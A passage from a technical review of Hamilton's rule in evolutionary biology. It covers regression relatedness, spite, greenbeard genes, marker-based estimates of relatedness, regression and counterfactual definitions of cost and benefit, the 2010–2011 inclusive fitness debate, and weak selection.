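| Defectors | 8 | 72 | 80 |

The average of $pq$ is 0.12, since 12 individuals in 100 are cooperators with a cooperating partner. Subtracting the product of the two averages, $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$, leaves a covariance of 0.08. The variance of $p$ is $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. So $r = 0.08/0.16 = 0.5$, which is also the difference between the share of cooperators with a cooperating partner (60%) and the share of defectors with one (10%).

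A common mistake is to set $r$ to 0.6, the proportion of cooperators' partners who cooperate. With $c = 1$ and $b = 1.8$, this gives $rb = 0.6 \times 1.8 = 1.08 > c$, which wrongly predicts that cooperation will spread. Cooperators average $1.08 - 1 = 0.08$ and defectors average 0.18 from the help they receive, so cooperation declines. It spreads only if $b$ is above 2.

Frank explains $r$ as a conversion between deviations from the population average. In the example, the average is 0.2. A cooperator is 0.8 above it and its partners are on average 0.4 above it, so $r = 1/2$. Each partner is in effect a copy of the actor with probability 1/2 and otherwise a random draw from the population. This was also true of the siblings, but the figures in the table would be the same if the partners were strangers who had somehow sorted themselves.

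Hamilton wrote in his 1963 letter that the "appropriate regression coefficient" must be very near Wright's $r$ if selection is slow. In 1970 he derived the regression from Price's equation, a general formula for how selection changes an average.

Hamilton's rule requires the regression, and the other two measures are correct to the extent that they approximate it. But calculating the regression requires knowing which individuals carry the allele, and field biologists seldom know this. The regression also describes a single generation, so a strongly selected allele may have a different $r$ in the next one.

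### Negative relatedness and spite

Since $r$ compares recipients with the population average, some must fall below that average. Consider a population of $N$ individuals, of whom $n$ are carriers. A carrier has $n-1$ carriers among its $N-1$ companions, and a non-carrier has $n$. For a partner drawn at random from the others,

$$r = \frac{n-1}{N-1} - \frac{n}{N-1} = -\frac{1}{N-1}.$$

This is $-\tfrac14$ in a population of five and about $-0.001$ in a population of a thousand.

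In his 1970 paper, Hamilton used negative relatedness to explain how selection could favour spite, behaviour that harms both the actor and the recipient. If the recipient loses $h$, then $b = -h$, and the rule becomes $-rh > c$, which can hold only if $r$ is negative. For a random recipient in a population of $N$, the condition is $h > (N-1)c$. The recipient must therefore lose more than four times as much as the actor in a population of five, and more than 999 times as much in a population of a thousand. As Rousset and Lehmann note in *Kin Selection*, Hamilton thought the opportunities for spite were limited.

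Harming random victims is arguably not spite. Suppose the actor loses $c$ offspring and the victim loses $h$, and the population stays the same size because these are replaced by offspring shared equally among all $N$ individuals. The actor regains $(c+h)/N$, which is more than $c$ exactly when $h > (N-1)c$. Indiscriminate harm therefore spreads only if it leaves the actor with more offspring than doing nothing would, which makes it selfish. In 1977 Jared Verner suggested that animals might defend larger territories than they need in order to keep others from breeding. This behaviour too would spread only if it gave the owner more offspring.

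Spite in the strict sense requires an actor to single out victims that are less likely than average to carry its allele. Gardner and West (2010), in *Greenbeards*, work out the extreme case, in a large population where carriers harm only non-carriers. A carrier's average relatedness to the whole population is zero. Its relatedness to the fraction $x$ who are carriers is 1, so its relatedness $r$ to the rest satisfies $x + (1-x)r = 0$, which gives

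$$r = -\frac{x}{1-x}.$$

The harm must be more than 99 times the cost at $x = 0.01$ and more than four times the cost at $x = 0.2$, where $r = -\tfrac14$. At $x = 0.5$, it only has to exceed the cost. Such an allele therefore has great difficulty spreading when it is rare, but spreads more easily as it becomes common.

The red fire ant has an allele like this. Workers that carry it use smell to identify prospective queens that lack it, and decapitate them. Despite this advantage, the allele has not replaced its rival, because ants with two copies of it die.

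### Green beards and other tags

The regression can be positive even when partners are not family. In 1975, Hamilton called kinship "just one way of getting positive regression" (quoted by Frank). He had described another way in his second 1964 paper, where he imagined a "supergene" that gives its carriers a noticeable feature, enables them to perceive it in others, and makes them respond to it socially. He admitted that this sounded improbable, but argued that the same objections would apply to animals choosing mates like themselves, which has clearly evolved. Dawkins later used a green beard as an example of such a feature, and biologists now call these genes greenbeards.

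If strangers meet at random in a large population, the average $r$ over all pairs is zero. David Queller concluded in 1984 that Hamilton's rule did not cover greenbeards. Gardner and West reply that $r$ should be averaged over the recipients of the help. If carriers of a greenbeard gene help only other carriers, every recipient has the gene, so $r = 1$ and the gene spreads whenever $b > c$. Their reply is convincing, and it applies beyond greenbeards, because one has to know whom an act affects before measuring relatedness for it.

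Gardner and West distinguish four kinds of greenbeard and give real examples of each. Their conditions, for a large population that mixes freely, are:

| What carriers do | Spreads if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Help carriers only | $b > c$ | *csa*, a gene that makes cells of a social amoeba stick together |
| Help everyone, but only carriers can use the help | $b > c/x$ | A plasmid (a small ring of DNA) with which a bacterium makes plants produce food that only plasmid carriers can eat |
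| Harm non-carriers only | $h > c(1-x)/x$ | The fire ant allele |
| Harm everyone, but carriers are immune | $h > c/x$ | Bacterial genes for a toxin and its antidote |

Only the first kind can spread when it is very rare, because the other three conditions become harder to meet as $x$ falls. Gardner and West solve this by considering a population divided into groups, where a globally rare gene can be common locally. With large groups, weak selection and an average of $M$ migrants per group per generation, a gene for harming non-carriers can invade if $h/c > 1 + 2M$. Genes that help or harm everyone need a ratio above $2 + 2M$. With one migrant per group per generation, these thresholds are 3 and 4.

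Greenbeards are also vulnerable to cheats that have the beard but do not help. If a mutation can separate the beard from the helping, cheats have an advantage at every frequency. Gardner and West therefore expect greenbeards mainly in microbes, whose simpler link between genes and traits may prevent this separation.

A tag can help cooperation evolve even if it isn't tied to the helping gene. In *Evolution of cooperation by phenotypic similarity*, Antal, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2008) modelled a population in which everyone meets everyone and each individual is tagged with a whole number. Offspring inherit the number, sometimes shifted up or down by one, and separately inherit a strategy, which is either to cooperate or not. Cooperators help only those with the same number. In a large population where tags change often and strategies rarely do, selection favours cooperation if $b/c$ is above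 $1 + 2/\sqrt3$, or about 2.15.

The model's condition can be written as $b/c > 1/r$, with $r = (G - \bar G)/(1 - \bar G)$. Here $G$ is the probability that two individuals with the same tag have the same strategy, and $\bar G$ is the corresponding probability for a random individual and one member of a same-tag pair. $\bar G$ differs slightly from the usual population average because it gives more weight to individuals with common tags. If a new strategy mutation appears about once every hundred generations, $G$ is about 0.9950 and $\bar G$ about 0.9907. Nearly everyone then has the same strategy, but $r$ is still 0.46.

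Calculating that figure does not require a family tree, although ancestry plays a part in the model. Two individuals with the same tag probably share a more recent common ancestor than two with different tags, so the tag is a rough sign of kinship. Under Gardner and West's definitions, this is kin recognition rather than a greenbeard effect, which requires the tag and the behaviour to come from the same gene or closely linked ones. Antal and colleagues also found that tags with many dimensions are better indicators of fellow cooperators, and that the critical ratio falls to 1 as the number of dimensions approaches infinity.

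### Estimating relatedness from genetic markers

Biologists studying wild animals usually don't know which genes affect helping, so they estimate $r$ from markers, places in the genome where individuals are known to differ. One approach is to apply the regression to each marker. Suppose an allele has a frequency of 0.2 in the population and 0.6 among an ant's nestmates, and the ant has two copies of it, a frequency of 1. The ant is 0.8 above the population average and its nestmates are 0.4 above it, so the estimate of $r$ is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. An estimate from a single marker is very unreliable, so biologists add up the nestmates' deviations and the ants' own deviations over many markers and many ants, then divide the first total by the second.

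Another approach estimates the probability of identity by descent. *Estimators for pairwise relatedness and individual inbreeding coefficients* uses this approach because it extends more easily to comparisons of all four gene copies in a pair of individuals. Speed and Balding (2015) found many measures in use for single-letter DNA differences, now the usual markers, but no good criteria for choosing among them.

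The choice of reference population can greatly change the measured relatedness. For example, suppose two valleys hold equal populations of an organism with one copy of each gene, and an allele has a frequency of 0.3 in one valley and 0.7 in the other. Individuals pair at random within each valley, so their relatedness measured against their own valley is zero. Measured against the pooled frequency of 0.5, the covariance between partners is $0.2^2 = 0.04$ and the variance is 0.25, so $r$ is 0.16, which is higher than the value for first cousins. The appropriate value depends on where the young compete. It is zero if they compete only within their own valley and 0.16 if they compete for places across both valleys.

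Researchers must still choose a reference, even with better software. Weir points out in *Estimation of Inbreeding Coefficients* that one cannot estimate an individual's inbreeding relative to a reference population without data from that population. The published methods at best estimate it relative to the average for a chosen set of gene copies.

Small samples give misleading estimates of relatedness if they also supply the baseline population frequencies. The average relatedness among the sampled animals is then $-1/(N-1)$, where $N$ is now the number sampled, so ten full siblings would have an average $r$ of $-\tfrac19$. The baseline should come from a large sample of the population in which the young compete.

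With few markers, two animals may also share alleles by chance rather than through a recent common ancestor, which inflates some pairwise estimates of relatedness. The method in *Triadic IBD coefficients and applications to estimating pairwise relatedness* reduces this inflation by adding a third individual to each comparison, which helps to show how much of the similarity is due to chance.

Speed and Balding note that the share of the genome two relatives have in common can be well above or below the value expected from their pedigree, so even a perfect estimate for one pair may differ from the pedigree figure. This matters less for Hamilton's rule, because selection depends on average relatedness across all the actors and recipients in the population. Sampling many pairs is therefore more useful than measuring one pair very precisely.

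A genome-wide estimate of $r$ may also be wrong for the gene under selection. If partners are similar because they share ancestors, and selection is weak, $r$ should be about the same throughout the genome. If they are similar because of a greenbeard gene, $r$ is high only at that gene and others close to it on the chromosome. Amoebae that stick together because of *csa* could have a genome-wide relatedness near zero but an $r$ of 1 for the behaviour in question.

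Genome-wide relatedness can mislead in a clone, where it is almost exactly 1 and suggests that cooperation should be complete. Hamilton pointed out that when a mutation first appears, its carrier's relatedness to every other member of the clone is zero at that gene. A selfish mutation therefore has an immediate advantage, and its spread slows only once its carriers are common and harm one another.

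## Defining cost and benefit

Even when $r$ is known, Hamilton's rule requires a single value for the cost and another for the benefit. In the donation game, these values are fixed because a cooperator always loses $c$ and its partner always gains $b$. In many real interactions, the cost and benefit of an act depend on what the partner does, so neither has an obvious single value. Theorists find one in two ways. The regression method fits a linear model to the offspring numbers of a whole population and takes the cost and benefit from its slopes. The counterfactual method works out what would change if one individual acted differently. The two methods give the same values when payoffs are additive, but usually not otherwise. Much of the disagreement over how general Hamilton's rule is comes from people using different definitions of cost and benefit.

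### A game in which help overlaps

Suppose an individual's fitness is

$$w = \text{constant} - p + 2.6q - 0.4pq.$$

A cooperator pays 1 and gives its partner 2.6, as in a donation game. When both cooperate, however, each loses a further 0.4, perhaps because two animals standing guard partly duplicate each other's work. The payoffs are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 1.2 | −1 |
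| Defector | 2.6 | 0 |

Let $r = \tfrac12$. A cooperator's partner then cooperates with probability $(1+x)/2$, and a defector's partner with probability $x/2$. The average payoff is $0.1 + 1.1x$ for cooperators and $1.3x$ for defectors, so the cooperators' advantage is $0.1 - 0.2x$. Cooperators increase until they make up half the population, and decline to half if they start above it.

A definition of cost and benefit should therefore give $rb > c$ below $x = 0.5$ and $rb < c$ above it. Setting $c = 1$ and $b = 2.6$ doesn't work, because $rb = 1.3$ then exceeds $c$ at every frequency, which would imply that cooperators take over.

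### From the Price equation to the rule

The regression method starts from the equation that George Price published in 1970. If offspring have the same type as their parent, the frequency of cooperators in the next generation is the number of offspring that cooperators have, divided by the number that everyone has. Writing $E$ for an average over the population and $\bar w$ for mean fitness, this is $E(wp)/\bar w$. Subtracting the present frequency $x$, which is the average of $p$, gives

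$$\Delta x = \frac{E(wp) - \bar w x}{\bar w} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,p)}{\bar w}.$$

This is the Price equation for a population without mutation or biased inheritance. Cooperators increase if being a cooperator is correlated with having more offspring, for whatever reason.

In 1992 David Queller combined this equation with a regression of fitness on an individual's own type and its partner's:

$$w = \alpha - cp + bq + e.$$

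The constants $\alpha$, $c$ and $b$ minimize the sum of the squared errors $e$. The cost $c$ is how much lower fitted fitness is for a cooperator than for a defector with the same kind of partner. The benefit $b$ is how much higher fitted fitness is for an individual whose partner cooperates than for one of the same type whose partner defects.

Substituting the regression into the covariance gives

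$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,p) = -c\,\mathrm{Var}(p) + b\,\mathrm{Cov}(q,p) + \mathrm{Cov}(e,p).$$

The last term is zero, because least-squares fitting always leaves errors that are uncorrelated with $p$. Since $\mathrm{Cov}(q,p) = r\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$,

$$\Delta x = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\bar w}\,(rb - c).$$

Both $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ and $\bar w$ are positive as long as both types are present and at least one individual reproduces, so cooperators increase exactly when $rb > c$. The derivation holds even if the line fits poorly.

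In the guarding game at $x = 0.5$, the best line is $0.05 - 1.2p + 2.4q$, leaving out the constant in the fitness formula. For a population of 16, it compares with the true payoffs as follows:

| Individual and partner | Number | Payoff | Fitted payoff | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator with cooperator | 6 | 1.2 | 1.25 | −0.05 |
| Cooperator with defector | 2 | −1 | −1.15 | +0.15 |
| Defector with cooperator | 2 | 2.6 | 2.45 | +0.15 |
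| Defector with defector | 6 | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

The line gives the wrong value for every individual, but its errors sum to zero among cooperators and among defectors, so it gives the right average for each type. With $b = 2.4$ and $c = 1.2$, $rb$ equals $c$, and the population's composition indeed stays the same.

Okasha and Martens (2016), in *The causal meaning of Hamilton’s rule*, give formulas for the fitted cost and benefit in any two-player game of this kind. In the guarding game they come to

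$$c = 1 + \frac{0.4(1+x)}{3}, \qquad b = 2.6 - \frac{0.4(1+x)}{3}.$$

As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the cost rises from 1.13 to 1.27 and the benefit falls from 2.47 to 2.33. At every frequency, $rb - c$ equals $0.1 - 0.2x$, which is exactly the cooperators' advantage. The drawback is that cost and benefit change with the make-up of the population, although the game stays the same.

### Asking what one individual's act changes

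One way to define the cost of an act is to ask how fitness would change if the individual acted differently. *Hamilton's rule* (2017) traces this counterfactual method to Samuel Karlin and Carlo Matessi in 1983. The cost is the individual's fitness if it defects minus its fitness if it cooperates, while everyone else behaves as before. The benefit is the difference its cooperation makes to its partner's fitness.

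In the guarding game, cooperating costs 1 with a defecting partner and 1.4 with a cooperating one, and the partner gains 2.6 or 2.2 respectively. To get a single cost and benefit, one has to decide whose behaviour to change. Okasha and Martens pick a defector at random and make it cooperate. One could equally pick a random cooperator and make it defect. Van Veelen (2018), in *Can Hamilton’s rule be violated?*, averages over the whole population. With $r = \tfrac12$, the values of $rb - c$ are:

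| Definition of cost and benefit | $x = 0.2$ | $x = 0.5$ | $x = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression (equals the true advantage) | 0.06 | 0 | −0.06 |
| Switch a random defector | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Switch a random cooperator | −0.06 | −0.15 | −0.24 |
| Average over everyone | 0.18 | 0 | −0.18 |

Selection compares individuals with different partners, but the switching experiment keeps each individual's partner the same. A defector made to cooperate still has a defector's partner. Real cooperators meet other cooperators more often, so they suffer the loss of 0.4 more often than the switched defector does. As a result, switching defectors suggests that cooperation should always spread, while switching cooperators suggests that it should always decline.

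The average over everyone has the right sign at all three frequencies, but only because of the value chosen for $r$. With $r = 0.48$, cooperators stop increasing at about 27% of the population, while the averaged counterfactual version predicts that they stop at about 42%.

The regression method is therefore better for describing the direction of selection. But a field biologist who prevents a bird from helping and counts the chicks measures a counterfactual cost, and using that number in the regression version of the rule can give the wrong answer.

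### Three versions of the rule

Birch and Okasha (2015), in *Kin Selection and Its Critics*, distinguish three versions of Hamilton's rule by what $b$ and $c$ stand for.

| Version | Cost and benefit | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Special | The payoffs written into a model | Payoffs are additive |
| Approximate | The rates at which fitness changes with small changes in the actor's trait and its partner's | Selection is weak, and genes affect the trait additively |
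| General | The regression coefficients | Almost none |

The special version is exact for the donation game but fails in the guarding game, while the general version is exact in both. The approximate version, which kin selection theorists use most, suits traits that vary continuously. Suppose that everyone in the guarding game cooperates with some probability $z$, and that mutants differ from this only slightly. A slight increase in cooperation then has a cost of $1 + 0.4z$ and a benefit of $2.6 - 0.4z$ per unit of increase, and selection raises $z$ until it reaches one half. The approximation does not require additive payoffs, because any smooth fitness function is nearly linear over a small enough change in behaviour.

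### The exchange of 2010 and 2011

In 2010, *Nature* published an attack on inclusive fitness theory with a section headed "Hamilton's rule almost never holds". This was Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson (2010), in *The evolution of eusociality*. (Eusocial species are those in which some individuals give up much or all of their own reproduction to rear others' young.) The following March, 137 biologists signed a reply, Abbot, Abe and colleagues (2011), in *Inclusive fitness theory and eusociality*. The main objections and replies were:

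| Nowak and colleagues (2010) | Abbot and colleagues (2011) |
|---|---|
| Inclusive fitness theory requires weak selection, additive interactions between pairs, and special population structures. | It requires none of these. Researchers assume them to make particular models easier to solve. |
| Where the theory works, it gives the same answer as ordinary population genetics, so it adds no insight. | It is built on population genetics, so the answers should agree. It adds an account of what adaptations are for. |
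| Nobody has tested the theory by measuring every quantity in an inclusive fitness calculation. | The theory has explained up to 96% of the variation in sex ratios across species and 66% within species. The average for studies in evolution and ecology is 5.4%. |
| High relatedness in insect colonies is a consequence of eusociality. The cause is the advantage of a nest that the insects can defend. | Eusociality has evolved only in monogamous lineages, and inclusive fitness theory explains why. |

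Birch and Okasha conclude that both sides were right about the rule's assumptions, because they meant different versions of it. Nowak and colleagues meant the special version, which needs restrictive assumptions, and the theorists who insisted that the rule needs none meant the general one.

That settles the matter for the rule, but not for inclusive fitness, which Abbot and colleagues called "as general as the genetical theory of natural selection itself". Birch points out that inclusive fitness depends on Hamilton's assumption that effects add. If a chick survives only because two helpers fed it, there is no right way to divide credit for its survival between them. Alan Grafen, who signed the 2011 reply, has written that how to define inclusive fitness without additivity is unsettled. *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* describes it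 as undefined to the extent that effects do not add. The reply therefore overstated the generality of inclusive fitness, since the general version of the rule holds in such cases but does not determine any individual's inclusive fitness.

The sex-ratio results are impressive, and hard to reconcile with the complaint that the theory had produced little. *Nowak et al. reply* (Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson 2011) objected that a precise understanding of sex ratios comes from population genetics and doesn't need inclusive fitness. This seems beside the point if biologists found the predictions by thinking about inclusive fitness. But the results can't support the general version, because a formula that is true of any data can't have predicted these data in particular. The predictions must have come from models with more specific assumptions.

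*Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality* extended the kind of model that Nowak and colleagues had used in 2010 and found, contrary to their conclusion, that relatedness was an important cause of eusociality. Nowak and Allen (2015) replied in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant* that the extensions modelled things that play no part in how eusociality evolves.

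### Whether the general version predicts anything

Nowak and colleagues also objected in 2011 that costs and benefits that make the rule always true are "no longer properties of individual phenotypes", because they depend on the whole population. In the guarding game, for example, the fitted cost changes with $x$ even though the act and its consequences for each kind of pair stay the same.

In *Limitations of inclusive fitness*, Allen, Nowak and Wilson (2013) went further, arguing that the data used to fit the line already show whether the allele increased, so the rule has nothing left to predict. Allen repeated this point in 2025. In *The general form of Hamilton’s rule makes no predictions*, Nowak, McAvoy and colleagues (2017) add that the fitted $b$ and $c$ depend on the change they are supposed to predict.

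Values of $b$ and $c$ measured in one generation are also unreliable for predicting later ones. In the guarding game, cooperators spread only until they make up half the population. A biologist who studied the game when 20% of the population cooperated would find $c = 1.16$ and $b = 2.44$. With $r = \tfrac12$, $rb$ is 1.22, which exceeds $c$, so treating these values as fixed would wrongly predict that cooperators take over. Someone who knew the payoffs could correct this by recalculating $b$ and $c$ at each frequency, but comparing the two types' average payoffs directly would be quicker.

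Defenders of the general version mostly accept this. Birch compares the rule to the statement that a candidate wins a US presidential election exactly when they win more than 269 electoral college votes. A state-by-state breakdown adds up to the national result but does not predict it. Frank values the regression for showing what Hamilton's rule means, but calls it "a poor method for analysis of actual problems". In his own models, he stopped using such regressions directly and instead looked for the behaviour that maximises fitness and how that behaviour changes with conditions.

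The fitted values also depend on which variables the biologist includes. Van Veelen imagines a species in which both siblings and cousins affect an individual's fitness. Adding cousins to a regression that includes only siblings generally changes both the cost and the benefit from siblings, yet both versions of the rule give the correct direction of selection. A regression can even leave out partners altogether. In the guarding game at $x = 0.2$, a regression of fitness on an individual's own type alone gives a cost of −0.06, as if cooperating raised the cooperator's own fitness, whereas including the partner gives 1.16. Statistical tests could help to choose between regressions, but they would sometimes select a curve, and the rule in its usual form needs a straight line.

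### Whether it explains anything

Allen and colleagues argue that the regression form of Hamilton's rule predicts nothing. They argue that it doesn't help to explain what happened either, because a regression finds correlations, which need not reflect causes. In one of their examples, a "hanger-on" seeks out successful individuals without affecting them, as a bird might join a thriving nest in the hope of inheriting it.

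For example, suppose four of twelve birds are hangers-on, and no bird affects any other. Two hangers-on have one offspring each and two have three. Each hanger-on has joined a different bird with three offspring. The remaining four birds are paired with one another and have one offspring each. Hangers-on and other birds both average two offspring, so the trait doesn't spread. The regression nevertheless gives $b = 2$ and $c = -1$. Those signs would normally indicate cooperation that benefits both parties.

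Allen and colleagues describe two similar mistakes. A jealous individual that attacks successful neighbours but harms them only slightly appears to be helping, because its victims still have more offspring than average. A nurse that gives weak help to struggling neighbours appears spiteful, because its patients still do badly.

Birch accepts that the regression coefficients need not measure causes, and defends the rule as a way of organising explanations. Any explanation of why a trait increased, he argues, belongs to one of four classes:

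- Indirect: $rb > 0$ and $c \geq 0$. The trait costs the actor something, and benefits to related recipients make up for it.
- Direct: $c < 0$ and $rb \leq 0$. The trait benefits the actor over its lifetime.
- Hybrid: $rb > 0$ and $c < 0$. Both kinds of benefit contribute.
- Non-selective: something other than fitness differences between organisms, such as chance, migration or mutation, is at least partly responsible. If $rb \leq c$, the explanation has to be of this kind.

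In the example of the hangers-on, $r$ is $-\tfrac12$, so $rb = c = -1$, and Birch's classes correctly imply that any increase in the trait must have a non-selective cause. If a trait lowers its bearer's lifetime reproduction and still spreads by selection, some source of relatedness must be present.

But the scheme can fail when partners share an environment. Suppose insects live in pairs at equal numbers of rich and poor sites, and each insect at a rich site has one extra offspring. An allele makes its carriers search for rich sites, at a cost of 0.6 offspring. As a result, each insect has a 90% chance of being a carrier at a rich site and a 10% chance at a poor site, whether or not its partner is a carrier. Carriers average 0.2 more offspring than non-carriers, so the allele spreads. The insects don't help each other, and a carrier's partner does well only because it lives at the same site.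 Yet the regression gives $r = 0.64$, $b = 0.49$ and $c = 0.11$, and by the signs Birch uses, this is an indirect explanation, in which help to relatives outweighs a personal cost. Classifying such a case correctly requires knowing how the trait works before fitting the line.

### A causal reading under stated conditions

Okasha and Martens look for an experiment whose result would equal the regression cost. They borrow an idea from Fisher, who in 1941 faced the same problem for two gene copies in one body rather than two partners in a game.

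At $x = 0.2$ in the guarding game, one defector in ten has a cooperating partner. Making randomly chosen defectors cooperate would therefore cost them 1.04 each on average. To get the regression cost of 1.16, one has to choose a group of defectors of whom four in ten have cooperating partners. Switching such a group, if it is small, leaves one measure of the pairing pattern unchanged:

$$\lambda = \frac{Q^2}{PR}.$$

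Here $P$ is the share of pairs in which both cooperate, $R$ is the share in which both defect, and $2Q$ is the share of mixed pairs. $\lambda$ is 1 when pairing is random, and it falls as individuals pair more often with their own type. The regression cost is the cost a fair experiment would measure if the pairing pattern counts as part of the environment and a fair experiment should hold the environment constant.

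Okasha and Martens acknowledge that the choice to hold $\lambda$ constant is the weak point. Relatedness, $r$, also measures the pairing pattern, but holding $r$ constant is not the same as holding $\lambda$ constant. At $x = 0.2$, a group of defectors chosen to keep $r$ at one half would have 35% cooperating partners and a cost of 1.14. Fisher gave no independent reason for preferring $\lambda$. Since Hamilton's rule already uses $r$, holding $r$ constant seems more natural, but the experiment and the regression then disagree.

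*Causal attribution by the chain rule* lists later work that connects Fisher's idea and the Price equation to formal methods for analysing interventions. Wild and West more simply assume from the start that social behaviour affects reproduction, and use the regression only to measure the size of the effect. This assumption is reasonable where observation or experiment has already shown that individuals affect one another, and it excludes the case of the hangers-on. The causal knowledge therefore comes from biology rather than from the regression.

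### Where a violation could be seen

Testing the general version is pointless if no possible data could conflict with it. Van Veelen therefore asks when a biologist could observe the counterfactual version giving the wrong answer. This requires non-additive payoffs and a population that stays long enough to be observed in a state where this version is wrong.

If cooperators do better together than apart, populations tend not to stay where the rule and selection disagree. Suppose the 0.4 in the guarding game is a bonus instead of a loss, and $r = 0.35$. When cooperators are rare, the counterfactual benefit is 2.6 and the cost is 1, so $rb$ is 0.91, which is less than the cost, and by the rule cooperation should not spread. It spreads anyway because the few cooperators who meet each other get the bonus. The disagreement lasts only until cooperators reach about 17% of the population, and selection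 soon carries them past that point.

With a loss of 0.4, as in the original game, the disagreement can last. At $r = 0.48$ the population settles at about 27% cooperators, where the averaged counterfactual $rb$ exceeds $c$ by about 0.09 although neither type is increasing. At $r = 0.42$ a population of defectors resists cooperators indefinitely, even though $rb$ is 1.09 and $c$ is 1. Van Veelen therefore advises looking for violations in species where cooperators and defectors coexist, and in all-or-nothing behaviour such as eating a broodmate. He does not expect violations where help varies by degrees and individuals differ little.

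Van Veelen also found that most published tests could not have detected a violation of Hamilton's rule. A survey had listed twelve explicit tests, all of which estimated cost and benefit by fitting a straight line. If relatedness is estimated from the same behavioural data, this method cannot produce a violation, yet four of the twelve tests reported one. Van Veelen thinks the most likely cause is the measure of relatedness. If a biologist estimates $r$ from genetic markers instead, a small sample can give a value far enough from the regression coefficient to create a spurious violation. He recommends fitting curves as well as straight lines. His 2025 paper, *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, goes further and replaces the question of whether the rule holds with the question of how fitness depends on behaviour.

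## What weak selection simplifies and when it misleads

Van Veelen expects no violations of Hamilton's rule where help varies by degrees and individuals differ little. Theorists call this weak selection, but they also use the term where a game barely changes anyone's reproduction. In the first case, trait differences are small, so a mutant behaves almost like everyone else, though the behaviour itself may matter a great deal to reproduction. In the second, payoff effects are small, but the strategies may be as different as always helping and never helping. *Evolutionary game theory* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009) describes small payoff effects as by far the more common assumption, but kin selection theorists more often assume small trait differences, which they call "δ-weak selection". In this report, $\delta$ scales payoffs, as before, and $\varepsilon$ is a small difference in a trait.

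### One game under both assumptions

In the guarding game, a guard pays 1 and gives its partner 2.6, and when both guard, each loses a further 0.4. Suppose $r = 0.42$ and a rare mutant that always guards appears in a population that never does. The mutant's partner guards 42% of the time, so the mutant's average payoff is $0.42 \times 1.2 - 0.58 \times 1 = -0.076$, compared with 0 for everyone else. When payoffs are multiplied by a small $\delta$, the mutant's disadvantage is $0.076\delta$. A smaller $\delta$ slows the mutants' decline but cannot reverse it, because it shrinks the synergy of −0.4 and all the other payoffs by the same factor.

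Now suppose that the mutant guards only with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Two mutants that meet both guard with probability $\varepsilon^2$, so the mutant's advantage is

$$(0.42 \times 2.6 - 1)\,\varepsilon - 0.42 \times 0.4\,\varepsilon^2 = 0.092\,\varepsilon - 0.168\,\varepsilon^2.$$

This is positive for any $\varepsilon$ below about 0.55. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the synergy reduces the advantage by less than 2%. Further small mutations increase guarding until everyone guards about 16% of the time. So with the same payoffs and relatedness, selection favours some guarding if mutants differ slightly from the rest, but none if individuals can only guard always or never.

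Weak selection removes only the synergy between two mutants. An extra act of guarding can still duplicate what the partner usually does, so its cost and benefit change as guarding becomes more common.

Synergy remains when payoffs have only small effects on fitness, but the analysis becomes simpler in other ways. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) shows that, in a standard model of a well-mixed population, the way payoffs translate into fitness does not affect the result if one keeps only terms proportional to $\delta$. The results differ when terms in $\delta^2$ matter.

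### Why relatedness can be calculated without selection

Selection on an allele can alter who is related to whom at that gene. If altruists have fewer surviving offspring, for example, clusters of altruists take longer to form. Under either kind of weak selection, one can ignore this. Suppose the allele's advantage is $\delta(rb - c)$, and selection shifts relatedness from its neutral value $r_0$ to $r_0 + k\delta$, where $k$ is some constant. The advantage becomes

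$$\delta(r_0 b - c) + kb\,\delta^2,$$

and the second term is negligible if $\delta$ is small enough, unless $r_0 b$ almost exactly equals $c$. With small trait differences, the argument is the same with $\varepsilon$ in place of $\delta$.

The shift in relatedness is small because births, deaths and migration rearrange relatives much faster than weak selection changes gene frequencies. *Two-level Fisher-Wright framework with selection and migration* (2011) works this out for a population divided into groups. When $\delta$ is small, the distribution of altruists among the groups depends on group size and the migration rate, and hardly at all on the payoffs. Biologists can therefore estimate $r$ from genetic markers that have no effect on fitness.

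Allen and McAvoy extend the idea to any population structure. They write each gene copy's fitness as its neutral value plus $\delta$ times a correction, then average the corrections over the states the population would drift through without selection. For additive payoffs, this average requires only the relatedness between pairs. Synergy can require more information about genetic resemblance, which also comes from the neutral process.

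### The marginal form of the rule

Taylor and Frank (1996), in *How to make a kin selection model*, turned the assumption of small trait differences into a general method. Let $w(y, y')$ be the fitness of an individual with trait $y$ whose partner has trait $y'$. Everyone has trait $z$, except for rare mutants with trait $z + \varepsilon$. A mutant's partner is also a mutant with probability $r$, so the partner's trait is on average $z + r\varepsilon$. If fitness changes smoothly with both traits, the mutant's advantage is approximately

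$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{\partial w}{\partial y} + r\,\frac{\partial w}{\partial y'}\right) = \varepsilon\,(rB - C),$$

with both slopes measured at $y = y' = z$. The marginal cost $C$ is the fitness an individual loses per unit of extra help it gives, and the marginal benefit $B$ is the fitness it gains per unit of extra help from its partner. Selection favours more helping when $rB > C$ and less when $rB < C$.

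For example, suppose that investing $z$ in help costs $z$ and gives the partner $2\sqrt{z}$, so that each further unit does less good than the one before. Then $C = 1$ and $B = 1/\sqrt{z}$. Selection raises investment while $r/\sqrt{z} > 1$ and lowers it when $r/\sqrt{z} < 1$, so investment settles at

$$z = r^2.$$

This is 0.25 for full siblings, about 0.06 for half-siblings and about 0.016 for first cousins.

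Using total instead of marginal costs and benefits gives a different answer. A sibling that invests 0.9 gives its partner about 1.90, half of which is 0.95, so $rb > c$, and such siblings would replace those that invest nothing. But mutants that invest slightly less would then replace them, and so on until investment falls to 0.25. Each sibling then receives a benefit of 1 at a cost of 0.25, a net gain of 0.75. If all siblings invested 1, each would have a net gain of 1, but a mutant that invested less would do better still.

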